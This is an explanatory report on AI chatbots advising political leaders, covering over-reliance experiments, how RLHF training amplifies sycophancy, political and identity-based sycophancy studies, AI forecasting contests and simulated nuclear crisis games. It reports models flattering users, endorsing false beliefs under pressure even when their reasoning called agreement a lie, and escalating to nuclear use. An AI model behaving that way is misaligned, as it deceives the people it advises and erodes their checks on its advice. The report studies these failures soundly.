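The executives may also have become more optimistic and more confident simply because they followed a chatbot whose forecasts were too high and too precise. The researchers chose Nvidia for its steep rise in price, according to Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, and this made it a hard case for a chatbot. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models forecast that recent trends in share prices will continue, although the returns on individual shares tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic,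 and the ranges they gave were too narrow.

The experiment covered only Nvidia's share price, so it can't show that ChatGPT makes executives worse at forecasting in general. If the price had jumped, the more optimistic group might have done better. The rise in confidence is more worrying because it came with a loss of accuracy. But the experiment had no group that reconsidered its forecasts without help, so it is unclear how much of either change came from ChatGPT.

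### Why leaders who discount advice might still over-rely on AI

Even if power makes people discount advice, leaders may still follow AI too much, partly because people who discount advice can still be swayed by it. In the tuition experiment, a student who felt one point more powerful than average would be expected to move about 39% of the way towards the adviser's figure. A president who moved that far towards a badly wrong estimate of a war's cost would be making a serious mistake.

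Another possibility is that leaders discount advice that contradicts them but welcome advice that agrees with them. The weight of advice cannot detect this, because it is undefined when the advice matches the person's first estimate. See and colleagues therefore measured how people respond to disagreement. Their results are compatible with a leader rejecting every objection from an AI system and being reassured whenever it agrees.

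A leader who ignores the AI whenever it disagrees would not be misled in any obvious way. Suppose, as before, that the leader is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no decisions and the AI system is right in 80, with independent errors. The AI would change none of the leader's decisions, so the leader would still be right 70 times, but it would agree with six of the 30 wrong decisions. If it also flattered the leader by agreeing in half of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed, it would agree with 18 of the 30.

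The AI's agreement does harm if the leader treats it as a reason not to ask anyone else. Suppose the leader's staff would catch half of the wrong decisions they saw and would never talk the leader out of a right one, but the leader consults them only when the AI has not agreed.

| | Wrong decisions the AI agrees with | Wrong decisions staff see | Wrong decisions staff correct | Right decisions in the end |
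|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | 30 | 15 | 85 |
| AI that doesn't flatter | 6 | 24 | 12 | 82 |
| AI that flatters | 18 | 12 | 6 | 76 |

With the flattering AI, the leader makes nine more mistakes than with no AI, even though the leader never changes a decision on its advice. Researchers who counted only changed answers would conclude that the AI had no influence. The extra mistakes come from skipping the staff. A leader who always asked them would be right 85 times in all three cases.

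Some direct evidence shows that professionals treat AI advice differently depending on whether it agrees with their own judgement. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not increase their trust. Wolczynski and colleagues describe similar findings among experienced radiologists, who were more likely to ignore correct AI advice when it contradicted their first diagnosis. The selective adherence that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found is related, but the advice in their study matched a stereotype rather than a judgement the participant had already made.

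But an officer who follows advice that matches their own view might have done the same thing without it. The police experiment is good evidence that officers don't follow AI blindly, and weaker evidence that advice matching their views does harm. To show harm, an experiment would have to find that people become more confident, or stop looking for other evidence, after an AI system agrees with them. Experiments on flattering chatbots come closer to testing this.

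The Nvidia experiment doesn't fully fit the theory either. If the executives were optimistic to begin with, ChatGPT's advice may have matched what they already thought. But the executives who talked to their peers became more cautious, so they did listen to doubts from equals. Perhaps a discussion among equals feels less like a challenge than advice does.

The timing of advice may matter as much as agreement. See and colleagues note that people discount advice particularly when they have already formed a judgement. The aircraft, tuition and share-price experiments all asked participants for an answer before showing them advice. A busy leader may instead ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar country before forming any view of it. Power could then do little to protect the leader from wrong advice, because the leader would have no first estimate to defend. If this is right, these experiments understate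 how much leaders would rely on AI for subjects they know little about.

Leaders might also accept advice from an AI that they would resent from a rival. The evidence for this is thin, and See and colleagues cite related findings that managers who worry about losing power may resist decision aids as well as group decisions. An experiment could settle much of this by simultaneously varying how powerful participants feel, whether the adviser is a person or an AI, and whether the advice agrees with them. None of the experiments described here varied all three.

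### From the laboratory to a head of government

The percentages from these experiments do not carry over to a head of government. Horowitz and Kahn say that identifying aircraft is a job for relatively low-level military personnel, not for elites in the White House. They argue that the public is a fair substitute for those personnel, which is reasonable, but a president's decisions are too different for the same argument to apply.

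The West Point error rates exclude the harder rounds because participants could not see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Many of a leader's most important questions, such as what a rival will do next, are similarly hard to check. But a leader usually has more than ten seconds to decide and a staff to consult, so leaders' error rates could be higher or lower than the cadets'.

Summaries of the research on power also go beyond the evidence. *Power, Confidence, and Decision-Making*, See and Morrison's short account of their study, written for New York University's business school, gives chief executives and presidents of countries as examples of powerful people who tend to ignore advice. But the two studies that measured power used young professionals and undergraduates. Even among the undergraduates, differences in how powerful people felt accounted for only about a ninth of the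 variation in how much advice they took. A president's power is therefore a poor predictor of whether that president will listen to advice.

Experimenters also give every participant the advice, whereas leaders choose whether to ask for it. An interviewee from public health and welfare told Yu and colleagues that decision-makers treat an AI recommendation as one more piece of information, and that personal stories and past experience usually sway people more. A minister who thinks this way may never consult a chatbot. Leaders who consult one every day probably trust it more than a randomly chosen participant would, so an average over all participants may understate the risk for them.

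The results on agreement are the most likely to apply to heads of government, who usually have strong views, because the police officers and radiologists were also professionals with views of their own. The best available evidence on how power affects people's use of AI advice is still indirect. The executives' experiment used senior people and a real chatbot but did not compare people with more and less power, while See and colleagues compared levels of power but used only human advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating the aircraft experiment with mid- and late-career officers, and using teams to study how standing orders affect reliance. Studying teams would be particularly useful because a head of government seldom receives advice alone.

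## Experiments on chatbots that agree with their users

Chatbots often agree with their users' mistakes, partly because of how developers train them.

### How training rewards agreement

When developers train a chatbot on people's ratings, the raters usually compare pairs of answers and pick the one they like better. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a score. Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often. If raters prefer answers that agree with the person asking, the reward model learns to give those answers higher scores.

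Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this does to a model. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this training.) In an idealised version, training reweights every possible answer by its score:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and β measures how strongly the training favours high scores. Suppose a user states something false and, before this training, the model would agree 20% of the time. If every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction, and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e (about 2.7), so the model agrees about 40% of the time. With β at 2, it agrees about 65%.

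By the same formula, training reduces agreement where corrections score higher. To see how often each happens, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

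In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it.

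### What the model can tell about the user

A model can fit its answer to a user's view only if it has some hint of that view, and one source of hints is the memory that some chatbots keep about each user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) tested models with two weeks of context from 38 people's real use. Memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in excessive agreement, including a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models echoed a user's viewpoint more only when they could accurately infer it.

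Stating the user's political affiliation can be enough to change a chatbot's answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans disagree strongly. When no affiliation was stated, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70–77% of the questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when they claimed to be a progressive Democrat. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

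Leaving out the label doesn't necessarily make a question neutral. Törnberg and Schimmel also gave the models 30 of the most partisan questions and asked which answer the questioner wanted to hear. With no label, the models picked the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. In a separate test, the models nearly always guessed that the unlabelled person was a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's account of its own workings is weak evidence, but a minister who hides a party affiliation may get an answer fitted to someone else.

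*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used 450 policy dilemmas and 13 models to separate the effect of an identity label from that of a stated opinion. The models that shifted most in response to opinions were not necessarily those that shifted most in response to labels. An aide who deletes "I think" from a prompt but leaves in "I work for a conservative minister" may therefore prevent sycophancy in one model but not in another.

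### The same policy question from two sides

Some government guidance advises officials to tell a chatbot who will read its answer, with a line such as "this is for Minister X". In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy organisation with offices in Germany and Switzerland, reports tests of how such details affect a chatbot's answers. In one test, the prompt asked for replies to two emails about a German parliamentary hearing on AI regulation. In one email, the office of Saskia Esken, of the centre-left SPD, supported strong rules; in the other, the office of Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right CDU, worried about sweeping ones. Both offices wanted to be "evidence-based" and asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The reply to Esken's office said the evidence favoured strong regulation, while the reply to Merz's office said it favoured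 caution, both with medium confidence.

AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician. But the emails also expressed opposite opinions, and the prompt asked the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient, so the name alone may have had little effect. AlgorithmWatch doesn't name the model that wrote these replies. It describes its tests as small-scale and found other cases where similar changes made no difference.

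The test also had no neutral version of the question. As an invented illustration, suppose a housing minister's staff ask a chatbot about a five-year rent freeze in three ways:

| Who asks | What the answer puts first | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who gives no view | Savings for current tenants and the risk of less building, side by side | A shorter freeze, with new construction |
| A supporter of the freeze | Savings for current tenants | Freeze rents |
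| An opponent of the freeze | The risk of less building | Don't freeze rents |

All three answers could contain the same facts and no false statements, so an aide who checked each one for errors would approve all three. The aide would notice the problem only by comparing the answers. If the aide asked only the supporter's version of the question, because the minister is known to like the freeze, the briefing would agree with the minister.

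A model's rating of an argument can also depend on whose name is attached to it. AlgorithmWatch had a model rate an argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1. The argument scored 0.78 when attributed to a university research institute and 0.58 when attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which usually opposes nuclear power. The model scored it lower because it treated the foundation's supposed change of mind as implausible. This effect could mislead a minister who wants to know how good an opponent's argument is, though it isn't sycophancy, because nothing about the user changed.

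*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports that these source tests consisted of 26 runs, 15 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 11 with GPT-4o. In eight runs, the ratings didn't change at all. Each run put the same text under several names in one conversation, so earlier ratings may have affected later ones. A larger follow-up avoided this by using separate requests, and collected 2,976 ratings, some from newer models. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average rating of 0.36 when it was attributed to the activist group CODEPINK and 0.64 when it was attributed to the College Republicans. A civil-rights argument scored about the same under both names. GPT-4o showed little effect of this kind.

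### How often models agree

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The researchers gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature. The models endorsed the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts and the harmful act in 47% of the statements.

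Their best-known result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This seems to be a gap in percentage points, since people's rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. The rate was zero because the researchers chose only posts whose writers forum users had judged to be in the wrong. The advice requests give a fairer comparison. People endorsed the action in 39% of them, and the models' rate seems to have been 48 percentage points higher.

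That study included GPT-4o and other models of its generation. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* covers 102 models, some as recent as September 2026, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each model received messages from a user leaning one way on a decision. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the imbalance has not changed significantly since 2024.

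These tests measure a model's first reply, but a determined leader may keep arguing. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had another AI play a user who was wrong, never gave in, and made a new argument each time. The table shows how often the model had endorsed the user's false belief or stereotype by its fifth and 25th replies, out of 100 conversations of each type.

| Model | False belief, by reply 5 | False belief, by reply 25 | Stereotype, by reply 5 | Stereotype, by reply 25 |
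|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false beliefs include the 2% to 8% of conversations in which the model got the facts wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the replies, including its own, but its verdicts matched a human's in 88 of 100 checked cases. Few real users are as stubborn as the simulated one, but five replies is an ordinary length for a conversation. Emotional appeals weakened the model's position 44% of the time, and a frustrated leader might well make them.

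More knowledge may not make models much less likely to give in to users who are wrong. Tang and colleagues could read the written reasoning of some models, and it still contained the correct answer in 50–89% of the cases they analysed where the model gave in. In one conversation about whether traffic lights detect cars by weight, DeepSeek V4 Pro described agreement as a lie in its reasoning but agreed anyway.

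### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an agreeable or a critical chatbot. Those who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

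Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in the reply but did not significantly reduce its effect on their judgement. Participants often described the agreeable chatbots as "objective" or "fair". Labelling a briefing to show that AI was used may therefore do little to protect a minister from flattery.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by contrast, found that chatting with an ordinary, mildly sycophantic chatbot brought the decisions of people who had first leaned in opposite directions closer together. Its 1,500 participants made decisions about matters such as investments, taxes and gifts to strangers. Without a chatbot, the two sides ended up about one standard deviation (a common measure of how widely choices vary) apart. The chat narrowed this gap by about a fifth and made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer. The study also surveyed 249 researchers,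 82% of whom had expected the gap to widen.

Participants could still learn from the ordinary chatbot, because 38% of the arguments it raised went against their leaning. When the researchers told the chatbot to make participants feel confident in their leaning, that share fell to 23%, and the gap was about as wide as with no chatbot.

The two studies made different comparisons, so their findings can both be right. Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable chatbot with a critical one and had no group without a chatbot. Neither study tested whether people stop consulting human advisers once a chatbot has agreed with them. A minister who has campaigned for a policy also leans much more strongly towards one option than someone deciding how to split three dollars with a stranger.

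### Can training or careful prompting solve it?

Developers can reduce sycophancy. GPT-5.6 Terra endorsed far fewer stereotypes than Gemini 3.1 Pro under the same pressure. OpenAI reduced much of the harm from its 2025 update within days by changing the model's standing instructions, and then restored the earlier version. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim. In the earlier example, a one-point penalty would cancel the advantage of agreeing and return the rate from 40% to 20%. Training would then no longer make the model more sycophantic, but the model would still agree with one false claim in five. They cite earlier experiments in which a simpler penalty worked, but they have not tested their own version. The method also needs a reliable way to detect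 agreement, which is difficult when a model agrees by choosing what to emphasise, as in the rent example.

It is less clear whether companies will try hard enough. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated agreeable replies 9–15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to use the agreeable chatbot again. But participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot to the more flattering one. Perhaps people like roughly the amount of agreement they already get. If so, companies have little commercial reason to change it.

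The evidence for careful prompting is weaker. AlgorithmWatch asked in its two emails for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainties, but the assessments still contradicted each other. Fu and colleagues had five models play a left-wing, centrist or right-wing character. This changed the models' initial positions but had little effect on how far a user's opinion or identity moved them.

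Withholding the leader's view and turning off the chatbot's memory should help more, because both remove the hints a model needs to agree with its user. An office could also ask the same question once as a supporter and once as an opponent, and rely only on the points that appear in both answers. AlgorithmWatch also recommends trying several prompts. None of these studies tested whether officials who take these steps make better decisions, and a leader who wants confirmation is unlikely to type the opponent's version unless someone else pushes them to.

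## Tests of how good AI advice on policy is

The worked examples so far assumed an AI adviser's accuracy, such as 80 right answers in 100. Nobody has measured that accuracy on the questions that reach a head of government, but researchers have tested AI systems on two related tasks, forecasting public events and choosing what to do in invented crises. The best systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Their choices in crises look much worse, but those tests are harder to interpret.

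### Forecasting public events

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest called the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems estimate the chances of future events. AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, and no AI had won before, according to the news agency AFP in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). A month earlier, with the contest still running, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had judged AI systems close to human performance, after writing in 2025 that they couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. (De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters.)

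The makers of these systems usually put a model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that leads it through a long research process (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that ordinary models were about six months behind the specialised ones by November. A minister who types a question into a chatbot is therefore probably getting a somewhat worse forecast than the contest results suggest.

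Metaculus also compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters chosen for their record on the site. On the summer 2026 questions, the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). This is a statistical tie, because chance would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten if the two teams were equally good.

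The score for each question compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the professionals gave an event a 70% chance and it happened, a score of −0.26 would mean that the bots gave it 69.8%. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged about −20, which is like giving the same event only 57%. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer round, down from nine in the spring.

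In the spring round, Metaculus asked the bots 297 questions and also asked the professionals 99 of them. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, what petrol would cost in the United States in April, and whether the AI company Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May. The answers to all the questions were known within a few months. A finance minister could use good forecasts like these, but they would answer only some of a leader's questions.

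The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar tie on a different set of questions. Superforecasters are people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute last collected their forecasts in 2024, so it extrapolated how well they would do on today's questions.

*Not So Fast* is a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. The company objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts. It also notes that forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, almost exactly matched the betting-market prices in its prompt.

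Copying a market price is a good way to forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, reliably beat the market prices they received. But a minister can look up a market price without an AI, and no market gives odds on whether a rival's private offer is sincere. The benchmark therefore can't show how well AI systems would forecast without someone else's estimate to start from.

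### Forecasting what a policy would do

Leaders usually want to know what will happen if they act. Alexander calls questions of this kind conditional, and reports that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year ago. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought AI still trailed the top superforecasters.

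Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a leader who treats it as advice. Suppose war spreads in 60% of grave crises and 20% of mild ones, whether or not the government sends troops. Governments send troops to 40 of 50 grave crises and 10 of 50 mild ones. War then spreads in 26 of the 50 crises with troops (52%) and in 14 of the 50 without them (28%). A forecaster who gave those figures would be right, but a president might conclude that sending troops nearly doubles the risk, when in this example it has no effect.

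The president needs a causal forecast, which compares sending troops with not sending them in the same crisis. An AI system could get closer to one by accounting for the severity of the crisis and many other circumstances that would take human forecasters too much work to consider. Alexander reports that at least one company tries this, but that no studies show how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test AI systems on the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

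A forecast can also change the event it describes. If a finance ministry receives an AI forecast that a bank will probably fail, and the forecast leaks, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) warns of such self-fulfilling prophecies and argues that predictions can close off options by presenting the future as fixed. Pérez-Ortiz still sees a role for AI as an assistant, and cites research in which language models improved people's forecasting accuracy by 23%.

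### Simulated nuclear crises

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected what the models did.

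Payne, of King's College London, then ran a longer test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, six between each pair of models and one of each model against itself. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and notified only the side whose action had changed.

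At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited strikes, in 95% of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) mentions only threats, but Payne gives the same figure for actual use. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
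|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but twice picked an action so extreme that a simulated accident turned it into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference. Still, an office that had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have greatly overestimated its caution.

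The rules probably explain some of the aggression. A side gained territory by choosing a more extreme action than its opponent, and won outright once it had gained enough. Some scenarios included a warning to the aggressor that "this opportunity may not come again", and this line appeared in the models' explanations for escalating. Payne did not have people play the same games, so we can't tell from the results whether human players would have been more restrained.

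The models were also playing leaders instead of advising them. A real adviser can offer several options, and a president can ask how many people each would kill, call an ally, or reject every option. Payne's results show that these models could argue fluently for using nuclear weapons in a game that rewarded escalation, but not how often a model would recommend using them to a real government or whether its leaders would follow the advice. Newer models have since replaced all three models tested, and Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to be confident of every finding.

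*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025), from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared seven models' recommendations on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances across 400 expert-written scenarios. Some models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, recommended significantly more escalation than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models also tended to recommend milder action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

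All seven models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the finding that a government's choice of AI supplier can make the advice it receives more or less hawkish. The benchmark measures which policies a model tends to recommend, but it can't measure whether the advice is good because the scenarios have no agreed right answer.

### What a good average leaves out

An adviser can be accurate on average and still fail on the decisions that matter most. Payne placed every action on a scale that reached 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions of its opponent's next move were wrong by only 85 points on average. But in one game with a deadline, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of 12 when it predicted that GPT-5.2 would make a nuclear demonstration, at 250 on the scale. Claude had assessed that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening because it had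 not followed through on a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear attack, at 850, and won the game.

Forecasting contests penalise confident mistakes. If the professionals give an event a 10% chance and the bots give it 1%, the bots gain about 10 points when it doesn't happen and lose about 230 when it does. They need about 24 such gains to offset one such loss. But the contest between bots and professionals gives every question equal weight, so a wrong forecast about a war lowers a bot's score no more than an equally wrong forecast about petrol prices. Metaculus also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the permitted range, so bots receive no penalty for their very worst ones.

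A leader making a one-off decision can't rely on errors averaging out. The past may also be a poor guide to an unprecedented event. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 leading forecasters, both human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year. AI solved one in September. Events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

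The model may also lack a decisive fact. Suppose a rival's foreign minister has privately promised to withdraw troops after an election. If the leader's office keeps this out of the prompt to protect the source, the model will advise as if the situation were more dangerous than it is. Payne's accident rule creates a similar problem, because a side that suffers an accidental attack cannot know it was unintended. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. In contests on public events, by contrast, forecasters can find much of what they need through a news search.

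Other questions would have no agreed answer even if everyone knew all the facts. Two advisers could agree that an intervention would probably save 10,000 civilians and lead to the deaths of 200 soldiers, and still disagree about whether to intervene. A forecasting score can't show which of them is right, and the leader would be accountable for the choice either way.

### When many offices use one model

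Average accuracy also doesn't measure whether advisers make the same mistakes. Suppose the foreign ministry, the defence ministry and the prime minister's office each ask an AI system whether a rival's troop movements are only an exercise, and each system is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together once in 1,000 questions. If all three offices use the same model and it makes the same errors each time, they will be wrong together once in 10. The prime minister sees three offices agree either way, but when they share the same errors, their agreement is no more evidence than a single answer.

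Buying from different suppliers may not solve this, because different products can contain the same model. Metaculus surveyed bot makers after the spring round, and the ten highest-ranked respondents had all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model. Nine had used GPT-5.4. The maker of the best open-source bot added Grok to a group of other models because its forecasts were less correlated with theirs.

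Models from different companies can also make the same mistake. In Payne's games with deadlines, Claude and Gemini both predicted from GPT-5.2's earlier restraint that it would hold back again, and both lost as a result. A human strategist might well have made the same mistake. A second opinion is most useful when it comes from someone with different information or a different way of reasoning, and another AI system may not have either.

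Combining more AI systems doesn't necessarily improve their forecasts. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored about 12 points per question below the professionals, while a team of the ten best bots nearly matched them. The larger team included many weak forecasters, so an office would do better to choose a few advisers that are accurate and different from one another.

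### How a more accurate adviser can do more harm

The harm from bad advice depends on how many errors the adviser makes, how many of them the staff catch and how much each of the others costs:

expected loss = number of errors × share not caught × cost per error

Suppose an AI system gives an office 100 recommendations a year and gets 10 of them wrong. Nine of the errors are routine and would cost 1 million each, while the tenth is serious and would cost 100 million. The staff know that the system is unreliable, so they check every recommendation and catch 80% of each kind of error.

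The office then buys a better system that makes only three errors a year, two routine and one serious. The staff find so few mistakes that they stop checking.

| | Routine errors | Serious errors | Share caught | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, everything checked | 9 | 1 | 80% | 21.8 million |
| New system, nothing checked | 2 | 1 | none | 102 million |
| New system, everything checked | 2 | 1 | 80% | 20.4 million |
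| New system, only high-stakes advice checked | 2 | 1 | 80% of serious errors | 22 million |

The new system makes 70% fewer errors than the old one but, without checks, causes nearly five times the loss. It does less harm than the old system only if staff still catch at least 79% of its errors. Without checks, it would do more harm even if every error were equally harmful, because three errors a year would get through instead of two. The gap is larger because some errors do more harm than others.

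These figures are invented, and the result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the new system fixes mostly routine errors, which is plausible if serious errors come from unusual situations. If it also removed the serious error, the office could safely stop checking. The second is that the staff stop checking altogether, whereas a real office might only check less.

None of this is a reason to keep the worse system. In the last row of the table, the office checks only high-stakes advice and does almost as well as when it checks everything, with much less work. But staff would have to recognise high-stakes advice before they knew how it would turn out. A recommendation to reschedule a naval exercise might look routine until a rival takes the new date as a sign of preparation for an attack.

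## Surveys and information requests on chatbot use in government

The harm AI advice can do in a government depends partly on how many people there consult it and for what, and governments publish little about either. Researchers and journalists have therefore requested ministers' prompts, questioned politicians, run parliamentary texts through AI detectors, and counted accounts and payments. Their results leave little doubt that politicians and their staff often write with AI, and far more than two years ago, but it is much less clear how often they take its advice.

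### Requests for ministers' prompts

In 2025, the magazine New Scientist used a freedom-of-information request to obtain the questions that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. AlgorithmWatch tried the same approach in Germany, requesting the prompts that the chancellor, the digital minister and the research minister had given to chatbots in their official capacities.

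The digital ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had so far used no AI chatbots "in his capacity as Digital Minister". But Wildberger had told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spent one to two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He said he gave the chatbot unsorted ideas, asked it to organise them and add two or three more, thought about the result, and then prompted it again, usually four or five times.

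Both statements could be true if the ministry counts these conversations as private thinking, because the request covered only official use. But AlgorithmWatch points out that a digital minister's thoughts about digital policy are hard to separate from the job. The interview seems to be better evidence of what happens, although a digital minister may have overstated the hours to look like a keen user.

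The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär. The Chancellery had not answered. AlgorithmWatch's *Summary* says the organisation had been waiting for a reply since January 2026, although Chancellor Friedrich Merz had publicly praised an AI tool's suggestions for a pensions law.

Other official sources revealed little more. When members of the German parliament from the party Die Linke asked about AI in the federal government, the government replied in October 2025, mostly by referring them to documents it had already published. The British government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious". Swiss newspapers have reported on GovGPT, a chatbot for federal officials, but AlgorithmWatch found no mention of it on government websites. This lack of information does not show that ministers are hiding heavy use. A broad request for prompts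 can take officials a long time to process, and some prompts will contain confidential material.

### What politicians say about their own use

Lithuania's public broadcaster, LRT, studied how politicians there use chatbots. AlgorithmWatch cites the study as evidence that ministers use them to structure ideas and organise information, which is similar to what Wildberger described. AlgorithmWatch gives no figures from the study, so its account doesn't show how many ministers use chatbots this way.

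For its report *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons*, the news agency The Canadian Press (2026) asked Canadian members of parliament about their use of AI, and their answers varied. The Conservative Sandra Cobena thought everybody was using AI. Luc Berthold, from the same party, used it for research and would probably keep a sentence if it was "really good". Two Liberals, Greg Fergus and Ben Carr, said they didn't use it. Scott Reid, another Conservative, had consulted an AI system during question period that same day to find out which House rule a heckler was breaking. He wanted to report the breach to the clerk, who could presumably have spotted a wrong answer at once, but few policy questions can be checked so easily.

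These politicians spoke to reporters under their own names and had reasons to play down their chatbot use. Euronews (2025) reported that Kyle and Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, both faced criticism when their use became known. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which nearly half of British respondents did not support parliamentarians using AI assistants.

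An anonymous survey would remove some of this pressure, but its result could still be far off if few people reply. Suppose 400 of a government's 1,000 senior officials take advice from chatbots. If 30% of these users and 10% of the other officials reply, the survey will receive 120 replies from users and 60 from non-users. Its estimate of the share of officials who use chatbots for advice will be 67%, when the true figure is 40%.

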